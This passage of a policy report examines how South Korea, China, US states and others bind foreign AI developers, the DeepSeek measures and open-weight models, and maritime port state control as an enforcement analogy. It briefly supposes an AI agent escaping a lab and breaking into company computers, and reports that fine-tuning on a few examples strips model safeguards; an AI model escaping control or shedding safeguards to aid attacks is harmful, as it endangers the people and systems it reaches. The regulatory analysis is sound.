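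For now, American authorities are asking similar questions. The US Federal Trade Commission formally demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. Virkkunen has also pointed out that several American states are investigating. These inquiries make it harder for the US government to portray the EU's requests as an attack on American business, but it might still object to a fine of several hundred million euros.

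## How South Korea, China and American states bind developers from elsewhere

The EU's duties apply to models supplied on its market. South Korea's law covers activity abroad that affects Koreans, and China's covers services that reach the Chinese public. Whether the laws of California, New York and Illinois apply depends mainly on a developer's computing power and revenue. These triggers determine which foreign developers a law covers, but if a developer has no assets in the country, whether it has any reason to obey depends on the sanction.

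| Law | What triggers the duties | Who answers locally | Final sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Activity abroad that affects the Korean market or users | A representative in Korea, for firms above a size threshold | Suspension order; fine of up to 30 million won (about $21,000) |
| China, generative AI measures | A service offered to the public in mainland China | No special representative for foreign providers | Blocking |
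| California, SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Nobody | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, if the model has a link to New York | A contact person, who can be anywhere | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as California; registration requires a link to Illinois | A contact person, who can be anywhere | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

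### South Korea: a local representative and a small fine

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to activities abroad that affect the Korean market or Korean users, according to Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*. This writes the effects doctrine into statute and seems to reach further than the EU's rule for models. If an AI agent escaped from a foreign laboratory and broke into a Korean company's computers, Korea would not have to argue that anyone had placed the agent on its market.

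A foreign firm with no address in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it passes any one of the three thresholds listed in Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

- Its total revenue in the previous year was more than 1 trillion won (about $660 million).
- Its revenue from AI services in the previous year was more than 10 billion won (about $6.6 million).
- It had more than a million daily users in Korea, on average, over the last three months of the previous year.

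A smaller firm may also need a representative if the Ministry of Science and ICT has fined it for defying a suspension or corrective order, according to the International Trade Administration, an American government agency that advises exporters.

The first threshold counts the whole company's sales, as The Asia Business Daily reported when the ministry published its draft rules. A very large developer therefore needs a representative even if it sells little in Korea. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a critical commentary, argues that the thresholds spare all but the largest technology companies. That is fair for the first and third thresholds, but the second is $6.6 million a year in AI revenue, which many start-ups earn.

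The representative can be a Korean company or law firm. According to Cooley, its job is to respond to government inquiries and safety reports. The EU's authorised representative must also keep the technical documentation and warn officials if the provider seems to be breaking the law.

Korea's maximum fine is only 30 million won. For a developer with revenue of 1 trillion won, that is 0.003 percent of revenue, and the EU's maximum of 3 percent would be a thousand times as much. A developer might well pay more to retain a Korean law firm for a year than it would be fined for failing to appoint one.

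Accounts differ on when the ministry can impose a fine. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that it can do so only after a company ignores a corrective order. But Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, citing Article 43(1), lists failure to appoint a representative as a separate ground, as does Cooley. They probably differ because the order has to come first only for some duties. Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) describes that sequence for the rules on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that can seriously affect people's rights. The ministry also announced a guidance period for fines, to limit confusion while the law is new.

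The ministry's more serious power is to order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. A developer with many Korean customers would lose far more from a suspension than from a fine. But the order goes to the developer, and the fine for defying it is again at most 30 million won (about $21,000). A company with no staff or property in Korea could keep its service running, and Korea would struggle to collect the fine.

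The Act's safety duties may not apply to anyone yet. They cover only models above certain technical thresholds, such as the total computation used in training. In January 2026 the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria, Asia News Network reports, though newer models may have met them since. A foreign developer whose models don't meet the criteria still has to tell Korean users that they are dealing with AI, but it has no safety assessment to give its representative.

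### China: filing before release, and blocking

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to foreign companies that serve the public in mainland China, but not to those that serve only users elsewhere, as Bird & Bird's *What You Need to Know About China's New Generative AI Measures* explains. They also exclude research and internal use, according to A&O Shearman's *Regulating generative AI*.

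In China, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities, so officials can examine a public chatbot before its release. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, normally sees the technical documentation for an ordinary model only if it asks.

Under Article 20, if a service from abroad breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, tells the relevant bodies to take "technical measures and other necessary measures" (Library of Congress translation, 2023). In practice, China can cut off access to the service. An earlier draft also included a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but the final version dropped it. Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* notes that regulators can still impose fines under other Chinese laws.

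Blocking lets China enforce its rules against developers that own nothing in its territory, which Korea and the EU both have trouble doing. The regulator does not need to find the developer, win a case against it or collect any money, because the network operators that carry out the block are in China. A foreign developer that wants Chinese customers therefore has a strong reason to comply.

Blocking a service that has not met the rules keeps most people in China from using it. Like any sales ban, a block does not stop criminals abroad from using the service, or its developer from training models and using them internally.

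Blocking a foreign service to protect users in China also harms legitimate users there, because it removes the whole service. Students and translators lose access along with fraudsters, and companies that relied on the service have to find a replacement. People can often get around a block by disguising their location, and those who most want to misuse a model have the most reason to try.

China's rules also cover much more than safety. A&O Shearman notes that AI-generated content must not relate to the subversion of state power, so a foreign chatbot could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still be blocked in China for its answers about politics. Another country could adopt the power to block foreign services without the political rules, but it would need legal authority over network operators and safeguards against using that authority for censorship.

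### The American states: computing power and revenue

The laws of California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including that of companies under common ownership or control. None of the three laws limits that figure to American sales.

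Neither definition mentions where the developer is based. The three laws differ in whether they also require a link to the state.

California's law has no such requirement, as the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows. Read literally, it covers any developer in the world that passes the computing threshold, even one with no Californian users. It also requires a large developer's safety framework to address the risks of models the company uses only internally. Whether the EU's AI Act covers such models is still in dispute.

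New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it does not cover a model built and used only inside a laboratory in Asia.

Illinois takes a middle course. In the engrossed bill, a late version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duties to publish a framework and report incidents have no territorial limit, but the duty to register applies only to large developers that develop, deploy or operate a model in Illinois.

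Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reads all three laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use. This seems right for New York, since a model that New Yorkers can use online is probably "deployed" there. California's law is worded more broadly than this reading, but the reading is a sensible guide to the cases a court would accept. American courts can hear a case only against a company with enough contact with the state, and a laboratory with no users, staff or business in California could probably have the case dismissed.

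From 1 January 2027, large developers must register with New York and Illinois before they offer a model there. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a registration statement that gives the company's address, three contacts for official inquiries and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. The contacts do not have to live in New York, so naming them gives the state someone to write to without putting anyone within reach of its courts. Registered developers also share the cost of the office that supervises them.

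Illinois will go furthest in checking developers' claims. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether they comply. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary, though the developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises. A private auditor could therefore work in a foreign developer's offices abroad under a contract the developer had signed. This avoids the rule against sending officials into another country without permission, but the developer's home government could still refuse the auditor a visa or forbid the company to share its data.

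Federal action could weaken all three laws. In December 2025 the White House ordered the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override state rules. Crowell & Moring reported in July 2026 that the Commission had not yet acted and doubted that such a standard would hold up in court without clear authority from Congress.

### Would these laws cover a Chinese laboratory?

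Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai offers its model worldwide and earns $5 million a year from American customers, including some in each of the three states. Its duties depend on how it trained the model and who owns it.

None of the state laws applies to a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, though the EU would presume that it posed systemic risk. An efficient laboratory can therefore build a very capable model without falling under the state laws.

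If the laboratory used 2 × 10^26 operations and has worldwide revenue of $300 million, it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The civil penalties for breaking these duties apply only to large developers, so the state could not fine the laboratory under these provisions.

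If the same laboratory belongs to a technology group with a revenue of $10 billion, it is a large frontier developer and is subject to the full set of duties, even though its American sales are small. Blocking American users would take it outside New York's law and Illinois's registration rule, but not the literal wording of California's law.

Under all three laws, only the state attorney general can sue for the main penalties. New York's supervising office can also charge an unregistered developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Three violations in New York could cost the large laboratory in Shanghai up to another $7 million, which is more than it earns from all its American customers in a year. It could reasonably leave the American market or ignore the penalty.

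A Chinese laboratory with no American assets could easily ignore a penalty, since a state would have little hope of collecting in China. A state that could not collect would also have no express power under any of the three laws to block the service, as China has under Article 20.

New York has begun to prepare for enforcement. Its registration portal is open, and the attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. But a spokesperson declined to give reporters details on how the state would deal with companies that fail to register, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports.

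The state will also publish a list of the large developers that have registered. A business choosing a supplier could notice that a well-known foreign developer was missing and ask why. But outsiders would often be unable to tell whether the developer was breaking the law or had stayed below the computing or revenue threshold.

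## DeepSeek and the problem of models that anyone can download

Fines, registration rules and website blocks work best against a developer that has to keep serving its customers. DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, runs a free app and website, but it also publishes its models' trained parameters, or weights. Anyone can download these open-weight models, change them and run them on their own computers without DeepSeek's help or knowledge.

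DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a cheap model that the company claimed could rival the leading American ones. Governments have been taking measures against DeepSeek ever since, although it does little business in their countries.

| Measure | Grounds | What it reached |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's order to DeepSeek, January 2025 | Data protection | The company and its app |
| Berlin's report to Apple and Google, June 2025 | Data protection | The app stores |
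| Bans on government devices, from January 2025 | Data protection and security | Officials' use of DeepSeek |
| US order to civilian agencies, July 2026 | National security | Agencies, their contractors, and copies of the model in their systems |

### From an app to the software built on it

In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where the data was stored. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

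Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to stop sending German users' data to China or withdraw its app. DeepSeek did neither. On 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, which obliges platforms to review such reports. Apple and Google, which unlike DeepSeek have offices and money in the EU, then had to decide whether to remove the app.

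Governments have also told their own staff not to use DeepSeek, a step that requires no power over the company. The Pentagon's IT agency began blocking it on 28 January 2025, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department barred it from their devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Three South Korean ministries followed in February, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

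The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further in an order signed on 24 July 2026 and made public on 19 October. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they have. They must also remove other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). The order therefore covers software that contains a downloaded copy of the model under another name. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the military and intelligence agencies have their own, narrower orders.

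Contractors must make a reasonable effort to find out whether they or their subcontractors have used DeepSeek in government work, and must report anything they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Outside government, the order applies only to contractors and subcontractors, under the federal rules on such orders in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. Other companies can still build on DeepSeek, and anyone can run it at home.

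The order also names only DeepSeek. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out that other Chinese open-weight models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen, have worried American security officials too. An agency that removes DeepSeek could replace it with Kimi without breaking the order.

The safety of the model was at most a secondary reason for each of these measures. DHS's main concern was that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the government could obtain what American officials type into the app. DHS also warned of possible malware and of harmful or biased answers, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. Outlook India's *US Orders Removal Of DeepSeek From Federal Agency Systems* notes that DHS described a risk but did not show that DeepSeek had transferred any government data.

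This objection applies much more to the app than to the weights. A Berlin company that runs the weights on its own servers need not send anything to China, so it avoids the problem Kamp raised. The safety risk remains, however, because if the model can help a user write malicious code, it can do so on a server in Berlin as well as on one in Hangzhou.

### Why the weights remain

Removing DeepSeek's app cuts people off from the company's servers but doesn't affect copies of the model they have already downloaded, which DeepSeek can't recall. The AI Act's exemption for open models does not cover those with systemic risk, so the Commission could ask DeepSeek to withdraw such a model, but downloaded copies would still work.

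A few dozen training examples can also remove a model's safeguards within minutes, according to a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

A state could forbid people to possess a model at all. None of these governments did so, and enforcing such a ban would mean searching private computers.

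### Who is still within reach

Most people who use an open model depend on a company to store it, run it or build a product with it. A state can place duties on those companies when they operate in its territory.

A state could order a site that hosts models to take down a named model, or to list the most capable models only with a published safety test. Hugging Face, an American company, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, Gomes notes. It could not test them all itself, but it could test the few near the frontier or demand evidence from whoever uploads them. A takedown would probably stop a law-abiding company from using the model, but it would not stop a criminal, who could get the same file from a site abroad.

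Cloud companies have more power over the largest models, because few people own the hardware to run them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and a recommended set-up uses 64 or more AI chips, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). A state could forbid cloud companies to offer an untested model, or require them to filter its answers and keep logs. The companies could also pay for tests, since they earn money from each model they offer.

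Smaller models escape this control. In the comparison Tom's Hardware reports, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. People who avoid the cloud therefore have to accept a weaker model for now. That disadvantage may not last, because the cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling fast. According to figures Gomes cites, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell more than 280-fold in two years.

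A firm that builds on DeepSeek's model, such as a bank with a customer chatbot, can check whether the chatbot reveals account details, add filters and report incidents. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive already gives such firms a reason to take care, because those that deploy modified models can be liable for defects. But a bank has little idea how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its findings would also do little to prevent this, because that person could download the model instead of using the bank's chatbot.

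The AI Act requires little of these firms, because few modifications use enough computation to make a firm the model's provider. Gomes points out that removing safeguards takes a negligible amount of computation.

**Large users.** A state can require its own agencies and, with suitable laws, its hospitals and power companies to use only models that have passed a test. The DHS order shows how hard compliance could be to check. ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* interprets the order as covering any technology built with the help of DeepSeek's models. On that reading, a contractor might have to find out whether a supplier's programmer once used DeepSeek to write some code.

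### Testing without the developer

A regulator can test an open foreign model by downloading it, but needs the developer's help to test a closed one. The EU waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos, which is closed. AISI has tested how well DeepSeek V4-Pro can carry out cyberattacks. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found security shortcomings, Outlook India reports.

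One public institute could test each leading open model and publish the results for hosts, cloud companies and buyers to use. That would be cheaper than making every bank run its own tests, and the institute's tests would probably be better.

These tests would supply only part of what DeepSeek left out. Outsiders can measure what the finished model does, but they can't see its training data or learn whether an earlier version escaped during development. The tests also start after publication. If DeepSeek had found a dangerous ability before release, it could have kept the weights private. An institute that finds the same ability a week later can warn people and ask hosts to remove the model, but some users will already have copies.

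### How long a floor on closed models holds

Suppose a safety floor requires American developers to put strong safeguards on any model that can break into hospital networks. Those safeguards lose much of their value once a foreign developer publishes an open model with the same ability. How long they keep that value depends on how far open models lag behind the safeguarded ones.

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the gap at four months. This was the average lag since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The difference was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

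In July 2026, AISI published an estimate for cyber abilities alone that put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test, which The Decoder describes.

- On 70 separate tasks, such as finding flaws in software, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from about four months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.
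- In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was about seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it used fewer scenarios.

A later Epoch AI analysis, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, near the top of AISI's range.

The most recent general estimate of the lag between open and closed models is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, it matched a score that a closed model had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

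All of these figures could be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a gap of four months would really be nearly eight. But the private tests have a weakness too, because the testers often reach Chinese models through outside companies that may run them badly.

A floor on closed models therefore seems to give defenders two to eight months to prepare. If a closed model that can break into hospital networks appears in January, hospitals have until some time between March and September to fix them. That time is useful if somebody warns the hospitals in January and they act. The period starts again with each new ability, so the floor still covers the most advanced models even as older abilities spread.

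The floor could also shorten the gap by delaying closed models. If it delays them by two months while open developers abroad carry on as before, the gap shrinks by two months. It would shrink less if open developers depend on copying closed models. In September 2026, American agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of training on the output of American models on an industrial scale, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). If the agencies are right, delaying the American models would delay the Chinese ones too.

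### The case against restriction

Open weights have benefits, including some for safety. Outside researchers can study a model directly, as AISI did, without asking its developer. Users can keep their data on their own systems, and no supplier can change the model or shut it off. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, compares this to owning rather than renting.

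Independence matters most to countries that can't train leading models themselves. According to a count Gomes cites, China and the United States together had 49 public cloud regions that offered AI chips, and the rest of the world had 52. A hospital in a country with no such region may have to choose between running a small open model on its own server and sending patients' data abroad.

Gomes also argues that restriction can make people less safe. If a government limits access without providing a supervised alternative, people turn to unofficial tools and foreign providers, where nobody can monitor what they do. He cites a survey by the consultancy Gartner in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. He adds that safeguards can be removed from closed models as well as open ones. Researchers stripped them from GPT-3.5 Turbo through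 OpenAI's own service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents.

The survey shows that people break bans, but it doesn't show that the bans increased harm, since some employees who would have used the tools presumably obeyed. The comparison with closed models also leaves out what happens after an attack. OpenAI can screen the examples that customers submit, close an account and repair the model for everyone, while DeepSeek can do nothing about a copy on someone else's computer.

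Gomes's argument is stronger against broad bans than against narrow ones. Most of the benefits he describes come from models far below the frontier, so a state could restrict only the few models that fail a test for severe dangers, and the hospital could keep its small model. A ban on all Chinese models would deprive users of much more, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind it.

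The United States could require Amazon to test a model like Ergo before publishing it, and to keep the weights private if the model failed. The government has no such power over DeepSeek or Moonshot, so it can restrict their models only after people start downloading them.

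## Port state control: how shipping enforces safety on foreign vessels

Countries that trade by sea have long had to deal with foreign operators whose home governments enforce safety rules badly or not at all. They respond with port state control, under which each country inspects the foreign ships that enter its ports. Inspectors can hold an unsafe ship until its owner repairs it, and the port can refuse entry to a ship that keeps failing inspections.

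### Flags of convenience

Every merchant ship flies the flag of the country that registers it. This country, the flag state, has almost exclusive jurisdiction over the ship on the high seas and must ensure that it is safe. But the owner chooses the flag. Many countries run open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships in return for fees. Critics call the flags of these countries "flags of convenience". A Greek company can register a ship in Liberia and never send it there, and landlocked Mongolia also has ships at sea under its flag.

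Escaping a law is easier for a shipowner, who mostly has to fill in forms, than for an offshore developer, who has to move its computers or its legal seat. Yet open registries differ a great deal, according to figures in the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (MoU), under which European countries and Canada share out ship inspections.

| Flag | Inspections in 2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | Current list |
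|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 2,221 | 105 | 4.7% | White |
| Panama | 1,891 | 103 | 5.4% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 1,657 | 55 | 3.3% | White |
| Netherlands | 832 | 13 | 1.6% | White |
| Comoros | 89 | 21 | 23.6% | Black |
| Tanzania | 85 | 24 | 28.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 35 | 12 | 34.3% | Black |

Ships registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, the best-known open registries, accounted for 35 percent of all inspections and did not do much worse than average. Port inspections may be part of the reason. An owner has little use for a cheap flag if it gets the ship stopped in Rotterdam, so a large registry has a commercial interest in keeping bad ships out.

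### One set of rules for every flag

Fourteen European countries started the Paris MoU system of port state control in 1982. It now has 27 active members, according to the overview in *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*, and Russia has been suspended since May 2022. Each member promises to inspect every ship the system marks as a priority and to carry out its share of the region's yearly inspections.

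Inspectors check foreign ships against international conventions rather than their own country's safety law. The main conventions are SOLAS on safety at sea, MARPOL on pollution and the Maritime Labour Convention on the treatment of crews. Under the conventions' rule of "no more favourable treatment", countries that have joined a convention hold ships in their ports to the same standard even if the ship's flag state never joined. An owner therefore can't escape a convention in those ports by choosing the flag of a country outside it. The European Union's *Directive amending Directive 2009/16/EC on port State control* (2024) repeats the rule and, with a few exceptions, also requires a more detailed inspection of ships whose flag state hasn't joined.

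### Choosing which ships to inspect

The members cannot examine every ship on every visit, so a shared database gives each ship a risk profile and recalculates it daily. The UK Government's *MSN 1832 (M) Amendment 2 The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations* (2025), a notice for shipowners, lists the profile's factors: the ship's type and age, its flag, the record of the company that runs it, the record of the organisation that certified it, and its own defects and detentions over the past 36 months. A high-risk ship is due for inspection six months after its last inspection in the region, a standard-risk ship after 12 months, and a low-risk ship after 36 months.

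The flag's record comes from three years of inspections. The Paris MoU takes 7 percent as an acceptable detention rate and allows a margin for chance. A flag with N inspections goes on the black list if its ships have had more detentions than

0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

Tanzanian ships had 205 inspections from 2023 to 2025, which gives a limit of 21 detentions, and they had 59. The limit for the white list comes from a similar formula with the margin subtracted, and flags between the two limits are grey. The standard is fairly lenient, since Panama is on the white list with a three-year detention rate of 5.9 percent, well above the average for all ships.

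Flag states often leave the surveys and certificates to private companies called classification societies. The Paris MoU grades these societies too, which gives a measure of how reliable their certificates are. Over the same three years, inspectors held the Norway-based society DNV responsible for defects in 26 detentions out of 18,350 inspections. They held the minor societies that the Paris MoU groups as "Other" responsible in 35 out of 342.

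### The Olga S, from arrival to ban

On 9 January 2026, Dutch inspectors in Rotterdam detained the Olga S, a Tanzanian-flagged ship. It was the ship's third detention in the region within 36 months, according to *M/V "OLGA S"* (2026), the Paris MoU notice announcing its second ban. A ship reaches that point in four steps.

1. **Selection:** The database shows whether the ship is due for inspection. A black-listed flag and earlier detentions both count against it.
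2. **Inspection:** The inspector checks the certificates and looks over the bridge, engine room, steering gear and crew quarters. If something seems seriously wrong, a more detailed inspection follows. A high-risk ship always gets an expanded one, and must stay in port until it is over.
3. **Detention:** If a defect is clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment, the ship may not leave until the hazard is gone. When the port cannot do the repairs, inspectors may let the ship sail to an agreed yard, normally without cargo.
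4. **Ban:** A ship with a black-listed flag faces a ban after its third detention in 36 months. For a grey-listed flag the period is 24 months.

The ban starts when the ship leaves port. It covers every port in the region except those of the ship's own flag state, though any port may let the ship in during an emergency. The Paris MoU's *Refusal of Access (Banning) Procedure and Notification Checklist* sets the minimum length at three months for a first ban and 12 months for a second, so the Olga S cannot return before early 2027. A third ban lasts 24 months and becomes permanent unless, by the end of that period, the ship has a white-listed flag, recognised certificates and a manager with a good record.

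A ban does not expire automatically. To have it lifted, the owner has to apply, produce papers from the flag state and the classification society, and pay for a new inspection. The ban stays with the ship even if it is later sold or reflagged. Bans do not make every owner comply. *Third Strike, Mansour Is Out* (Maritime Professional, 2014) reports that the Mansour M was banned in 2011 and 2013, then again in 2014 after it left Rhodes without meeting the inspectors' conditions.

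Ships under white-listed flags do not currently face a first ban for repeated detentions. From 6 July 2027, they will face one after a third detention in 24 months under the EU's amended directive. New lists of high, medium and low performers will replace the white, grey and black lists at about the same time.

Bans are rare. In 2025 the members carried out 16,474 inspections and found defects in 9,879 of them. They detained ships 688 times, or in 4.18 percent of inspections, and issued 19 bans. Detention is probably the bigger worry for most owners, since a detained ship earns nothing while the owner still has to pay its crew.

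### Does it make ships safer?

On 688 occasions in 2025, inspectors stopped a ship they considered hazardous from returning to sea in its existing condition. It is harder to establish whether the system also makes owners keep better ships.

The Tokyo MOU, the equivalent agreement for Asia and the Pacific, says that port state control works. Its members carried out 35,546 inspections in 2025, the most in its history, according to its *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. World Ports' summary, *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, presents the falling casualty rate and its strong correlation with the detention rate as proof of success. But the Tokyo MOU is judging its own work, and the two rates would also fall together if owners had replaced old ships for commercial reasons.

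If anything, European figures suggest the opposite. The detention rate was about 3 percent just before the pandemic and has been close to 4 percent or above since 2022. The Paris MoU looked for a single type of defect that would explain the rise and found none. But inspectors deliberately select risky ships, so the rate could have risen because ships got worse or because inspectors got better at choosing which to inspect. EU lawmakers wrote in the 2024 directive that the safety profile of ships calling at EU ports had improved over the previous decade.

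Inspections have also found problems that a check of certificates alone would miss. In autumn 2025, Paris MoU members checked how ships treat ballast water, which can carry invasive species. The Paris MoU (2026) reported that most ships had the right documents, but often the equipment did not work properly or the crew did not know the procedures.

Some owners cheat more openly. Romanian inspectors detained the Lily Ha, which flew the flag of Togo, in Constanta in December 2025, then agreed to let it sail to a repair yard in Türkiye. It left in January and never arrived, according to the Paris MoU's *M/V "LILY HA"* (2026). Of the 45 bans issued from 2023 to 2025, 11 were for failing to go to the agreed repair yard. The Paris MoU is also seeing more ships that fraudulently claim the flag of a country that never registered them.

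### Fishing boats that go elsewhere

An owner can also avoid inspection by using other ports, which is best measured in fishing. The Port State Measures Agreement, a treaty in force since 2016, requires its parties to name the ports where foreign fishing vessels may land their catch, to inspect those vessels and to turn away illegal fish. It had 84 parties by September 2025, counting the EU as one. Dialogue Earth's *China joins major treaty to curb illegal fishing* reports that China joined that April.

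*Leveraging port state measures to combat illegal, unreported, and unregulated fishing* (Selig, Wabnitz and colleagues, 2025) uses satellite tracks to compare vessel behavior in the five years before and after the treaty took effect. It covers vessels above 300 gross tons, which do most high-seas fishing, and estimates each catch from engine power and hours spent fishing. Stanford Center for Ocean Solutions' *More scrutiny of domestic fishing fleets at ports* gives the main results.

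- The share of the estimated catch landed in countries that had joined the treaty doubled between 2016 and 2021.
- Vessels had to travel nearly twice as far on average to land their catch in a country that had not joined.
- The share landed in the vessel's own flag state rose from 31 to 46 percent.
- Visits to treaty ports by vessels that had changed flag were 30 percent higher than in 2010–2015.

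The first two results are encouraging, but they partly follow from the treaty's growth. When a country joins, its ports move from one group to the other even if no vessel changes course, and the nearest port outside the treaty gets further away. The doubled distance therefore shows that avoiding the treaty has become more expensive, but not how many vessels made the longer trip to hide something.

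The other two results suggest that owners can avoid the treaty without sending their vessels farther. Its inspections cover foreign vessels, and although Article 20 calls for equally effective measures against domestic ones, countries apply it unevenly. A vessel that takes the flag of the country where it lands its fish becomes domestic and may escape inspection. The data do not show why owners changed flags, and some surely had other reasons. But a safety floor that was stricter for foreign AI developers than for local ones would give foreign developers a similar incentive to operate through a local subsidiary.

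Illegal catch does not seem to have simply moved to other countries. Pew Charitable Trusts' *1 international treaty has helped fight illegal fishing for a decade* (2026) reports, from 2017, 2020 and 2023 data, that the risk of receiving illegal catch fell for parties to the treaty. It also fell for non-parties, probably because 13 of the largest regional fishing bodies had adopted similar rules. But Pew Charitable Trusts' *illegal fishing treaty is helping ports to stop illicit catch* (2026) finds that high-risk vessels tend to visit countries with weak rules or weak enforcement. Pew promotes the treaty and had staff among Selig's co-authors, so this support is not fully independent.

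### The shadow fleet

Some ships never need to call at strict ports. The shadow fleet, mostly old tankers with hidden owners and doubtful insurance, carries oil from countries under sanctions, such as Russia and Iran. A tanker can load in a Russian Baltic port, pass Denmark and unload in India. Since the Paris MoU suspended Russia, it has covered neither port.

The Paris MoU admits that port state control has "inherent limitations" against ships that intentionally avoid its members' ports. Such ships can pass uninspected close to a member's coast, where an accident could spill oil on its beaches. Under the law of the sea, foreign ships have a right of passage through coastal waters, so the coastal state usually cannot stop them just to inspect them. A ship with a false flag has less protection, because a warship may board a vessel that has no nationality.

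The shadow fleet also makes the official statistics look better than they should. Only 2.68 percent of oil tanker inspections in the Paris region led to detention in 2025, well below the average for all ships. But the tankers most likely to fail an inspection may never enter the region's ports, in which case the figure leaves them out.

Ships can avoid ports on this scale only if they have somewhere else to go. The shadow fleet can stay out of Rotterdam because buyers elsewhere want the oil and their ports let the ships in. The fishing treaty made avoidance harder by covering more of the alternative ports.

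### The right to refuse entry

A port lies in a state's internal waters, which are part of its territory, so the state may set conditions for entry. A ship that comes in voluntarily accepts the state's jurisdiction, as the Lotus did at Constantinople. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea even lets a port state prosecute a visiting ship for an earlier discharge of pollution on the high seas, if the discharge broke internationally agreed rules.

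A state can also give up part of its right to refuse ships by treaty. Parties to a 1923 convention on maritime ports promised to give one another's ships equal access. They can still turn away a ship that fails a safety rule applied to every flag, but would find it hard to justify banning all of another party's ships because that party runs a poor registry. Some bilateral treaties go further and guarantee entry. Before copying port state control for AI, a country would have to check what it has already promised about foreign digital services.

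### What carries over to AI

Shipping had conventions before it had coordinated inspections. AI has no agreed standard for which tests a model must pass or what score it needs. A ship inspector who finds a jammed fire door can cite the rule it breaks, but an official who finds that a model helps with one hacking task in five has no agreed limit to compare that result with.

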